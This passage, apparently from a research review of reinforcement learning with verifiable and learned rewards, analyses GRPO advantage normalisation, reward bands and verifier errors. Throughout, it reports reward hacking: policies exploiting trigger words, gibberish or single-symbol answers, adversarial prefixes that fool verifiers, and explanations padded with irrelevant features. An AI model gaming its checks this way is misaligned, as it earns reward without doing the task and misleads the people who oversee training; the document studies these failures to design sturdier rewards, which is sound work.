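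*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves that no normalised advantage in a group of K responses can exceed (K − 1)/√K, which is 1.5 for a group of four. The standard deviation used here divides by K rather than K − 1, which raises the ceiling to √(K − 1), or 1.73. A single correct answer among three equally wrong ones reaches this ceiling, but so does a wrong answer that the reward model scores 0.001 above three tied ones.

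### When the reward model decides alone

Under the earlier bound, the policy with the highest average reward loses at most the width in verified success. This bound does not apply to GRPO with the division, because training no longer maximises the average reward.

In an invented example, the reward model overrates a habit that two of the four responses in each group have. On hard problems all four responses fail, and the habit raises the reward from −0.05 to 0.05. On easier problems the habit spoils the answer, so responses with it get −0.05 and those without it get 0.95. The habit gains 0.1 on a hard problem and loses 1 on an easier one, so it raises the average reward only if hard problems outnumber easier ones by more than ten to one. After the division, though, the advantages are +1 and −1 in both kinds of group. One hard problem now reinforces the habit as strongly as one easier problem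 discourages it, so the habit spreads once hard problems are in the majority.

Groups in which every response gets the same verdict are common. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on verified answers alone and measured the share of responses with zero advantage. With a 0-or-1 reward, these are exactly the responses in such groups. Their share rose from about 40 percent to 69 percent during training, as the policy came to solve more problems on every attempt. Under a hybrid reward, the learned score would have set the direction of learning for all of these responses.

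A hybrid reward also has the most to add in these groups. Tao and colleagues attribute much of HERO's gain to them, and grading the rejected responses did better in HERO's ablation. But training can also exploit any systematic error in the reward model at full strength on these problems.

### How good is the evidence?

A clean test would be to train a policy twice on the same banded reward, with and without the division, on problems where most groups fail. No one appears to have published this experiment for a learned score.

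Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems and added a second reward A, worth 0 or 1, to the verdict V. In one setting A rewarded responses shorter than 200 tokens, and in another it rewarded negative final answers, which are correct for only about 5 percent of the problems. Under the weighted sum 0.9V + 0.1A, any correct answer scores at least 0.8 higher than any wrong one.

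With the negative-answer reward, the smaller model still learned to answer with a negative number almost every time. Its final accuracy was 2 to 3 percent, compared with 31 percent for training on correctness alone. A policy that nearly always gives negative answers also earns less combined reward, about 0.12 on average, whereas the policy trained on correctness alone would have earned about 0.28. An algorithm that reliably maximised average reward would therefore not have settled on negative answers.

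Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the division step in the normalisation. When a group contains no correct answer, its rewards are all either 0 or 0.1, and normalisation produces the same advantages as if A had full weight. Most groups were like this at first, because the untrained model solved only 14 percent of the held-out problems in four attempts. Lowering the weight on A from 0.5 to 0.1 delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. At a weight of 0.1, the larger model withstood the negative-answer reward but not the brevity reward. With the brevity reward, it solved 21 percent of the problems in four attempts, compared with 63 percent when it was rewarded for correctness alone.

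The second reward was a simple rule, however, and a learned score may be harder to exploit. The team also ran the version without the division only with equal weights, where the shortcut earns a higher average reward than solving the problems, so that run was bound to favour the shortcut. The experiment shows that a reward with a tenth of the total weight can dominate training, but it doesn't measure how much the division contributed.

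Evidence with learned scores comes from image generation. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes reward models that give nearly identical scores to similar images. The division then magnifies the small differences and the policy over-optimises for them, which the paper calls an "illusory advantage". These reward models have no verifier, so the situation is much like a group of responses that all receive the same verdict. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) calculates a similar effect for verifiable rewards in groups of eight, where dividing by the small spread of almost equal rewards produces a large push.

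A gate avoids half of the problem, because rejected responses all get the same reward and the division has no differences to magnify. With such a gate, Li and colleagues' models kept most of their accuracy under the brevity reward. They solved 45 and 58 percent of the problems in four attempts, compared with 48 and 63 percent when rewarded for correctness alone, and their responses were 33 and 44 percent shorter. But when the verifier accepts every response in a group, the secondary reward alone still determines the update.

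### Dropping groups, or dropping the division

Several changes to the algorithm restore a cap on the update. The table applies four of them to the two groups above.

| Treatment | All rejected: largest advantage | One accepted: its advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 1.42 | 1.73 |
| Drop groups with a uniform verdict | None | 1.73 |
| Subtract the mean without dividing | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Divide by at least 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.73 |
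| Normalise verdict and score separately, with weight 0.1 on the score | 0.14 | 1.56 to 1.91 |

DAPO, a training recipe from 2025, drops groups in which every response gets the same verdict and draws new prompts until the batch is full, a technique called *dynamic sampling*. With a 0-or-1 reward, this discards nothing useful. With a hybrid reward, the filter has to compare verdicts instead of rewards, since the learned scores almost always differ. Filtering by verdict prevents the exploitation that uniform groups allow, but it also discards the ranking of failures on hard problems. VeriGate instead keeps the uniform groups and uses its process reward model only in them. Dynamic sampling also takes more computation. If 69 percent of groups are uniform, as they were late in the run by Tan and colleagues, the policy has to write about 3.2 times as many groups to fill a batch.

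Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, omits the division, so a difference of 0.1 in reward stays a difference of 0.1 in advantage in every group, and the width of the band again limits the learned signal. That signal is then weak on hard problems, and strengthening it requires a wider band, which loosens the limit on how much success can be lost. The cap also applies less firmly to a whole run than to a single group. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale updates by their recent size, so small advantages can still add up to large changes if nearly every group has a uniform verdict.

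Removing the division can also prevent the policy from learning a useful minor reward. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, ordinary GRPO averaged 76 percent correct format and 30.2 percent accuracy. Without the division, accuracy was almost the same, at 29.3 percent, but correct format fell to 0 percent. The team attributes this failure to instability. The format reward's small range probably contributed, because the division gives that reward extra weight in groups where the correctness rewards are equal.

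A milder change keeps the division but sets a minimum for the denominator. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses a minimum of 0.1 when standardising a different quantity, which measures how closely a response's internal activations resemble those of known hacks. For the rewards in the table, the same minimum cuts the largest advantage in the all-rejected group from 1.42 to 0.53 and leaves the mixed group unchanged. In groups of eight, the standard deviation of mixed verdicts is never below 0.33, so the minimum could be raised to that level without weakening the verifier. A learned term with a width of 0.1 could then produce an advantage of at most about 0.3 in a uniform group. This is only arithmetic and has not been tested in training.

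*STAR-GRPO* (2026) assesses each response in two ways, uses both assessments to estimate how reliable the scores are, and shrinks the advantages of groups with unreliable scores. The paper reports that this limited the influence of poorly supported scores in two reward-hacking settings. The method needs a second assessment of every response, and scores may still look reliable when both assessments share an error.

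### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them, so that, with a weight λ on the learned score,

A = z(V) + λ z(s)

where z(…) is GRPO's usual normalisation, applied to one reward at a time. Liu and colleagues developed it because ordinary GRPO loses information when it normalises a sum. For example, in a group of two responses, total rewards of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as total rewards of 0 and 2.

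Separate normalisation also applies the weight λ after the division, so the division can't cancel it. In an all-rejected group, z(V) is 0 and the advantages are λ z(s), so a weight of 0.1 reduces them to a tenth. In a mixed group, every accepted response keeps a higher advantage than every rejected one if λ is below √(2/K), which is 0.5 for groups of eight. This is because the normalised verdicts of an accepted and a rejected response differ by at least 2, while two normalised scores in a group of K differ by at most √(2K). GDPO then divides all advantages by their standard deviation across the whole batch. This preserves the relative sizes of advantages in different groups, but if almost every group in the batch has uniform verdicts, it undoes most of the reduction that λ made to the learned score's influence.

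With equal weights, separate normalisation gives no such protection. Li and colleagues tested a similar method, MO-GRPO, with the negative-answer reward, and both Qwen models solved only 2 to 3 percent of the problems in four attempts. Liu and colleagues themselves found weights hard to set. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often responses exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better and raised accuracy on the AIME competition problems from 53.1 to 57.7 percent. Simple programs computed both rewards, so these results don't show what a small weight on a learned score would do.

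PAPO combines separate normalisation with a gate. A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, scores the reasoning in each correct response as 0, 0.5 or 1. PAPO normalises these scores among the correct responses only and adds the result to the normalised verdict at full weight. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 51.3 percent with PAPO, 46.3 percent with verdicts alone and 46.7 percent with the product of the two rewards, normalised once. Tan and colleagues attribute the product's weak result to the verdict's dominance in groups with both correct and incorrect responses, the same effect as in the group above with one accepted response.

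At full weight, the learned score can bring a correct response's advantage close to that of a wrong answer. In a group of eight with three wrong answers, a correct response that the judge rates poorly can get −1.23 if the other four correct ones tie, while the wrong answers get −1.29. The order never reverses in groups of eight, but it can in larger ones. In a group of sixteen with twelve correct answers, a single poorly rated correct answer can get −2.74, while the wrong answers get −1.73.

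Tan and colleagues also tested a poor score by replacing the judge with a signal based only on length. When they normalised this signal among correct responses, accuracy reached 47.0 percent and then fell to 40.5 percent. When they normalised it over the whole group, accuracy fell to 1.7 percent. Restricting the score to correct responses prevented the worst collapse, but the bad score still reduced accuracy, so PAPO's gains depend on a good judge. Their judge also saw a reference solution, which many learned reward models do not see.

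Some methods change the reward order on purpose. Liu and Xie's ordering guarantee covers total rewards but not token advantages, because their algorithm gives each function in a solution its own reward and normalises it across four attempts. Leaving aside a small term for how the parts fit together, a function that passes all its tests can earn 0.96 in a solution with a wrong final answer, while one that fails every check can earn 0.75 in a solution with a correct answer. The better function then gets the higher advantage, which is sensible when hidden tests supply the reward. If a learned model scored the functions instead, the same rule would let its errors outweigh the correctness of the final answer.

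### Guaranteeing a negative advantage

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of an advantage but not its sign, so a designer can state the guarantee in terms of signs, for instance that no response that breaks a rule may get a positive advantage. Bands alone do not ensure this. Suppose the verifier accepts one response in sixteen, both of HERO's reward bands have a half-width of 0.1, and the rejected responses are spread evenly over their band. The mean reward is then about 0.056, so the highest-scored rejected response, which earns 0.1, gets a small positive advantage of about 0.19.

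Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *RLMR*, a paper from the AAAI 2026 conference, build the sign into the reward for creative writing. A reward model trained on 200,000 human comparisons scores the quality of the writing. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, checks requirements such as a word limit, and a response passes only if it meets all of them. Each violating response then loses a penalty δ, recalculated for every group:

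δ ≥ (n m + n γ − S) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of responses, k the number of violations, m the highest writing score among the violators and S the sum of all scores. The formula puts every violator at least γ below the new mean. The team usually set γ to 0.5.

In RLMR's example, three responses score 8, 8 and 3, the second breaks a rule, and γ is 1. The penalty is 4, so the rewards become 8, 4 and 3, with a mean of 5. The rule-breaking response gets a negative advantage, as intended, but at −0.46 it is still higher than the −0.93 of the weak response that obeyed the rules. RLMR guarantees that a rule-breaking response gets a negative advantage, but not that every compliant response ranks above it.

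The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B. WritingBench gives a quality score, and WriteEval gives the percentage of responses that a language model preferred to a reference text. ComplexBench and IFEval measure how well responses follow instructions, in percent.

| Training | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.93 | 74.78 | 83.36 |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 7.95 | 68.42 | 80.41 |
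| Rule check only | 5.73 | 1.24 | 83.94 | 82.77 |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.40 | 73.91 | 84.04 |
| RLMR without filtering | 7.34 | 9.31 | 77.83 | 87.14 |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56 | 79.04 | 86.65 |

Training on the writing score alone looked like reward hacking. That run reached the highest writing rewards, but its responses grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average and its instruction following got worse. RLMR raised IFEval from 83.36 to 86.65 percent and also improved the writing scores. However, it was mainly compared with an equal average of the two signals, each rescaled to between 0 and 1, which leaves no margin between violating and compliant responses. RLMR has not been compared with a narrow band.

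The human evaluation is harder to interpret. The abstract reports a 72.75 percent win rate in pairwise comparisons by experts, but Liao and colleagues don't explain how this figure relates to the detailed results. In those results, from 200 writing tasks, RLMR won 45.5 percent of comparisons against training on the writing score alone and 33.5 percent against the equal average, with ties counted separately.

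RLMR's guarantee also holds only if at least one response in the group is compliant. Advantages in a group sum to zero, so if every response breaks a rule, no penalty can make all their advantages negative. RLMR therefore drops such groups, along with those in which all the writing scores are very high or very low. In the remaining groups where every response obeys the rules, no penalty applies, so the writing reward model's scores alone determine which responses the policy learns from.

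## What happens when the check accepts wrong answers?

Anchoring limits the harm from the reward model's errors by letting the verifier determine most of the reward, but this makes the verifier's errors more harmful. A wrong response that passes the check gets the full reward for a correct one, whatever the cap on the learned score. With HERO's narrower bands, such a response gets at least 0.95, even if the reward model scores it low.

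Wrongly accepted answers get the strongest reinforcement on hard problems. If all eight solutions in a group are wrong and the verifier accepts one, the verdicts are the same as for a group with one correct solution. The accepted solution therefore gets the largest advantage possible in a group of that size.

### How errors change the average reward

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of verifier error. Random errors depend only on whether the response is correct, so their rate stays constant during training. Systematic errors depend on what the response contains, such as a phrase or a number format, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid them.

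Random errors have a simple effect on the average reward. Let C be 1 if a response is truly correct and 0 if it is not. Write ρ₀ for the false positive rate and ρ₁ for the false negative rate, the share of correct responses that the verifier rejects. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write the average verifiable reward as

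E[V] = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) C

If the check accepts 10 percent of incorrect responses (ρ₀ = 0.1) and rejects 20 percent of correct ones (ρ₁ = 0.2), an incorrect response earns an average reward of 0.1 and a correct one earns 0.8. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but a more accurate policy still earns more on average. A policy that is right 60 percent of the time averages 0.52, and one that is right 70 percent of the time averages 0.59.

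Because of the smaller gap, a capped score can also reduce true success by more than the earlier limit of w. Each point of true success now adds less to the reward, so the loss can reach w / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁). At these error rates, a width w of 0.1 allows a loss of about 14 percentage points instead of 10.

When a verifier's errors are systematic, it matters a lot whether it accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. The invented examples below start from a policy that is right 60 percent of the time.

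| Error in the check | Average reward at the start | Highest possible average reward | Accuracy needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.00 | 100 percent |
| Randomly rejects 20 percent of correct responses | 0.48 | 0.80 | 100 percent |
| Randomly accepts 10 percent of incorrect responses | 0.64 | 1.00 | 100 percent |
| Rejects decimals, which half the responses use | 0.30 | 1.00 | 100 percent |
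| Accepts any response with a certain phrase, which 2 percent contain | 0.61 | 1.00 | None |

A policy can adapt to the decimal rule by writing fractions, without losing accuracy. The phrase rule causes the smallest error at the start, but it is the only one that lets a policy get the maximum reward without solving anything. A policy cannot adapt to some systematic false negatives. If a verifier rejects every answer on some topic, the policy gets no useful signal there.

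### Correcting for random errors

If the designer knows both error rates, a simple formula removes their effect on the average. Cai and colleagues replace the verdict with

R̂ = (V − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

At the rates above, an accepted response gets about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. A correct response, which passes 80 percent of the time, averages exactly 1, and an incorrect one exactly 0.

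In ordinary GRPO, the normalisation would cancel this *backward correction*, just as it cancels HERO's prompt weight. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly in the update instead of the usual advantages.

The second method, the *forward correction*, requires only the false negative rate, ρ₁. It weights the update for an accepted response by ρ₁ (0.2 in the example) and for a rejected one by ρ₁ − 1 (−0.8). These weights average 0 for a correct response and −0.7 for an incorrect one. Training therefore makes incorrect responses less likely, which leaves more probability for correct ones.

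To estimate ρ₁ during training, Cai and colleagues had a small language model, TinyV, recheck a random sample of the responses a rule had rejected. The table compares this method with three simpler rewards by average single-attempt accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | Rule only | Language-model judge only | Rule + rechecks | Rechecks + forward correction |
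|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction beat the plain rule by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Rewarding responses that the rule rejected but TinyV accepted did worse than the plain rule for three of the four models, probably because TinyV also accepted some wrong answers. The forward correction uses TinyV's verdicts to estimate a rate, so individual mistakes should affect it less.

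Both formulas assume that error rates are known, stable and the same for all responses. The forward correction still worked well when the estimate of ρ₁ was wrong. The backward correction got worse when Cai and colleagues overestimated the rates, because its denominator became small and magnified the noise. They also tested error rates that varied with response format, with a false negative rate of 5 percent for some formats and 45 percent for others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 17.6 percent without correction, 31.2 percent with the backward correction and 31.9 percent with the forward correction.

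That test kept the false positive rate at 20 percent for every format, so the policy could not raise its reward by choosing a format in which wrong answers passed more often. If a policy finds such a loophole, the false positive rate on its answers rises towards 1, far above the old estimate. With the rates from the example, the backward correction would give a reward of 1.29 for each successful exploit, more than the uncorrected verdict would.

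### How much noise is tolerable?

Researchers disagree about how much error training can tolerate without a correction. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) are optimistic in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, deliberately corrupting the test results, and then evaluated the model on 90 other problems with the correct tests. In their main experiment, each error reversed every test result for all the responses in a group.

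Without noise, the model passed 89.0 percent of the tests, averaged over two late evaluations. Its score stayed within 1 point of this at every tested noise rate up to 20 percent, was about 2 points lower at 30 percent, and fell substantially at 40 percent and above. These estimates are uncertain. At 20 percent noise, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

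A short calculation explains much of this tolerance. Reversing every result turns a reward r into 1 − r, which flips the sign of every advantage A in the group. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p) A + p (−A) = (1 − 2p) A

At 20 percent noise, the signal keeps 60 percent of its strength and still pushes the policy in the right direction on average. The policy also had no consistent mistake to learn, because Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up.

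Errors that affect responses separately may do more harm than errors that affect a whole group, because they can change how responses rank within the group. At a noise rate of 10 percent, the best score was 89.1 percent when errors affected whole groups, 86.4 percent when they affected single responses and 85.4 percent when they affected single test results. The last two figures each come from only two runs.

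Other results with random noise also conflict. Egashira and colleagues cite one team that reported little loss with 40 percent of labels flipped, but Cai and colleagues found a larger effect. In their format test, uncorrected training left the model below its starting accuracy of 20.3 percent, so noise can make a model worse as well as slow its training. Egashira and colleagues also describe work by Zhu and Kang (2026), who replaced the reference answers. Random answers made performance collapse completely, and wrong answers from another language model reduced the gains.

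One run by Plesner and colleagues suggests that training may not tolerate persistent errors, and they do not claim that it does. They replaced the unit tests with a judge, a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the policy's best score was 87.1 percent. With a judge of 4 billion, the policy reached 70.4 percent early in training and then fell to 65.2 percent, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90 percent of correct results, but a larger share of the results the smaller judge accepted were wrong. The falling score and rising reward resemble reward hacking, though Plesner and colleagues made only one run with each judge and did not identify a specific exploit.

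### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues planted specific faults in a verifier and tracked what the policy learned from them. The task was adding and subtracting decimal numbers, so a program could compute the true answer to every problem and measure the real error rates throughout training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which both started at about 20 percent accuracy and reached about 90 percent with a perfect verifier.

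| Planted fault | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false positives (20 percent) or false negatives (50 percent) | Slower rise, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | Slower rise, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Much slower rise |
| Accepts answers close to the true value | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
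| Accepts any response containing "python" | Collapses to near zero |

The policies adapted even to the verifier that rejected English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repeated English words.

When the verifier accepted approximate answers, it passed nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost all responses then earned the same reward, so the model had little to learn from. Under an anchored reward, the learned score alone would direct training at that point, and the model could start exploiting it again.

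The two trigger words led to different results because the policy learned a different habit with each. The policy trained with "Certainly" put the word at the start of a mostly sound calculation, while the one trained with "python" wrote a program it could not run, then invented the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's *conditional advantage*, computing each response's advantage from its true correctness and averaging over the responses that contain the trigger. A negative value means responses with the trigger tend to be worse than the others in their groups.

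In repeats of the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers, phrases that were common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while common phrases with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative advantage tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them, because the correct part of the reward discouraged them.

A verifier's initial error rate is a poor predictor of how training will end. In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate answers that the verifier accepted, keeping only values above the true answer or only values below it. This verifier made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided range taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate consistently. Using the perfect verifier on every tenth step mostly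 repaired the plateaus but only slowed the collapse; using it on every second step prevented the collapse.

### Language models as verifiers in mathematics

Verifiers in real use also have faults that nobody planted. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied these in mathematics in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. The rule-based verifiers they tested, like the rules in HERO's comparison, almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected about 14 percent of correct ones on average, and more when a stronger model wrote the responses.

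Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid verifier. A rule checks each answer first, and a language model checks only the answers the rule rejects. The model can overturn a rejection but not an acceptance, so it reduces false negatives but can add false positives and cannot remove those the rule has already accepted.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained with GRPO on DeepscaleR, a set of mathematics problems. When a rule alone checked the answers, the best checkpoint averaged 55.0 percent on six benchmarks. Adding DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no special training as a verifier, raised this to 57.3 percent. On a set of general science questions, where the rule recognised only 47 percent of correct answers, using both verifiers scored 3.6 points higher than using the rule alone.

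The team then fine-tuned the same small model to verify answers. On ordinary responses that the rule had rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. To detect exploitation during training, they sampled responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o, a much stronger model, judge them as well.

For about 450 iterations, the fine-tuned verifier's reward stayed close to GPT-4o's. Then the training reward surged, while the reward based on GPT-4o's verdicts later fell steeply and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to produce single symbols such as "{" and long stretches of meaningless text, both of which the verifier wrongly accepted. Even the best checkpoint from this run reached only 55.6 percent, so this verifier had produced a worse policy despite doing better on ordinary responses.

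Huang and colleagues next tried 13 kinds of fake answer on many verifiers, using 471 problems. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of four of these kinds. An "adversarial prefix" is a sentence claiming that the answer is correct.

| Verifier | Adversarial prefix | Answer explanation | Empty symbols | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before fine-tuning | 21.7 | 25.5 | 23.6 | 20.8 |
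| The same model, after fine-tuning | 35.0 | 27.6 | 29.5 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.2 | 61.6 | 29.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Fine-tuning made most of these attacks succeed more often. It halved the success rate of gibberish, but the policy exploited gibberish anyway. An attack doesn't need to work often, because training makes any version that succeeds more common.

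The verifier was already easy to fool before fine-tuning, yet the policy trained against it showed no reward hacking. Huang and colleagues suspect their policy wasn't strong enough to find the weaknesses. If so, the same verifier may fail with a stronger policy or a longer run.

The most resistant verifier in the table, xVerify-3B-Ia, gives a verdict directly, while the weaker ones first write out their reasoning, and text in the answer can steer that reasoning. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy against xVerify-3B-Ia, and the verifier's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. This is encouraging, but it is a single run with one policy.

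### Measuring a check before training

Huang and colleagues had to rely on a stronger model as their ground truth. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can compute the true reward exactly, including the quality of the reasons given. A list of rules determines whether to allow or block a software agent's action. Ten features, such as the user's role and the sensitivity of the data, describe the situation and can combine in 124,416 ways. The policy is given the situation, the rules and the decision, and writes a few sentences explaining the decision.

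The program checks every combination to find which features settle the decision. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the same decision whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is a minimal reason if removing any feature would make it insufficient. The true reward is mainly the F1 score, which balances precision and recall. Precision is the share of the cited features that appear in some minimal reason, and recall is the share of the best-matching minimal reason that the explanation cites.

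One explanation from late in training cited eight features, of which only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its true reward was about 0.55. A verifier that checks only whether the cited features are sufficient gave it a perfect score of 1, because adding irrelevant features can never make a sufficient set insufficient.

The team created seven kinds of verifier, each with a single fault, and measured two properties before training. *Selection error* is the chance that a verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher when their true rewards differ. A tie in the verifier's scores counts as half an error. Suppose three explanations have true rewards of 1.0, 0.55 and 0.3, and a verifier scores them 0.9, 1.0 and 0.2. It orders one of the three pairs wrongly, so its selection error is one third. If it scored all three 1, every pair would tie and its selection error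 would be one half, the same as guessing. The *signed gap* is the verifier's average score minus the average true reward. A verifier is optimistic if the gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

The team trained Qwen3-4B against each verifier for 150 steps, starting from a true reward of 0.731. The table gives the final true reward on unseen rule lists, with two figures where the team ran two seeds.

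| Verifier | Fault | Selection error | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the decision word | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Noise, 5 percent | Randomly misreads cited features | 0.080 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15 percent | Randomly misreads cited features | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
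| Noise, 30 percent | Randomly misreads cited features | 0.351 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one rule | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | A model identifies the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

Arunkumar and colleagues group these results into four outcomes, the first of which is hacking. In one run with the sufficiency verifier, the trained reward ended at 0.940 while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy padded its explanations with irrelevant features, as the team had predicted. Their word count did not rise, so a monitor that tracked only length would have missed the problem. The recall-only verifier, which also does not penalise extra features, produced the same behaviour.

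Checking only the outcome led to a problem called "starvation". Nearly every explanation contained the right decision word, so 137 of the 150 steps had no differences in reward and produced no update.

Random noise weakened the signal instead. The 15 percent rate applies to each of ten features, so it affects about 80 percent of explanations and is hard to compare with the 15 percent that Plesner and colleagues applied to whole groups. The effect of the noise also depended on the optimiser. With an earlier recipe that had a higher learning rate, smaller groups and no limit on the size of each update, the same noise reduced true reward to 0.083.

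Outdated rules, coarse categories and the language-model judge led to the fourth outcome, little harm. These verifiers often gave explanations the wrong score but usually ranked them correctly, and GRPO learns mostly from the ranking.

### What replicated and what did not

For the first set of runs, the team fitted a formula to the damage, meaning the true reward lost compared with training on the exact verifier:

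damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with an update

The fitted β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. An optimistic error rewards bad behaviour that the policy can learn, whereas a pessimistic one mostly withholds reward from good behaviour. In the sufficiency run described above, 54.7 percent of steps produced an update, so the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 ≈ 0.21, close to the observed loss of 0.204. The team fitted the formula to these same runs, so the match does not test its predictions.

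They then rewrote the training program and varied the model, the initial training and the numerical precision. The sufficiency verifier reduced true reward in all ten new comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage for a given selection error, although how much more is very uncertain. The damage was smaller than before, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with an original average of 0.218. The formula had predicted a loss of 0.311 for a run that lost only 0.084. They ruled out several explanations, including numerical precision, but did not find the cause.

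A better starting policy made exploitation more likely in one case. Phi-3.5-mini at first lost 0.017 under the sufficiency verifier, which is indistinguishable from zero, but it lost 0.087 after longer initial training. This supports Huang and colleagues' suspicion that a weak policy may fail to find a flaw that a stronger one would exploit.

The study also tried 14 real access policies, but they were too easy to be a useful test of the damage. Even with the exact verifier, training produced no update on 85 of 150 steps. No model trained in the study had more than about 4 billion parameters, and several results, including the one for the judge, come from a single run.

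The judge's harmlessness is consistent with the failure in mathematics because the two models had different jobs. The judge, a version of Claude Haiku, only listed the features an explanation cited, and an exact program calculated the reward from that list. In mathematics, the fine-tuned verifier alone decided whether an answer was correct, so a single symbol that it wrongly accepted earned the full reward. The judge also faced far less optimization pressure. The policy trained against it wrote eight explanations per step for 150 steps, or 1,200 in total, while the exploit in mathematics appeared only after about 450 iterations.

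Selection error can reveal a verifier's flaw before training only if the test examples trigger it. Arunkumar and colleagues included explanations padded with every feature, so their test could show that the sufficiency verifier rewarded padding. Huang and colleagues first tested their fine-tuned verifier on ordinary responses, where it looked better than the original. They added single brackets and gibberish to their tests only after the policy had started exploiting them.

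## What can still be exploited when the check covers only part of the task?

A check can always be right about what it tests and still miss much of what the user wants. Comparing a final number with a reference doesn't test the explanation, and counting words doesn't test their meaning. Anchoring protects only the qualities that the check tests. The reward model still determines which passing responses score higher, so its biases can shape everything else about them. On prompts without a check, the reward model determines the whole reward. The policy can also exploit the check itself by meeting its literal terms and neglecting the rest of the task.

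### How bias spreads among accepted responses

The earlier bound limits only the loss of verified success, so it doesn't cover qualities that the check ignores. Suppose a model can answer in two styles, each correct 80 percent of the time. One gives a short, clear explanation, and the other adds headings and repetition. The reward model is biased towards length and formatting, so it gives the padded style an extra 0.05 on average. Since both styles have the same verified success, the policy with the highest average reward always pads. Narrowing the band until the extra reward is 0.0005 doesn't change this.

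Keeping rewards within a narrow band can help when training includes a KL penalty, because a small extra reward may not outweigh the penalty for moving away from the starting model. But when every response in a group passes the check, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards enlarges the small differences between them again.

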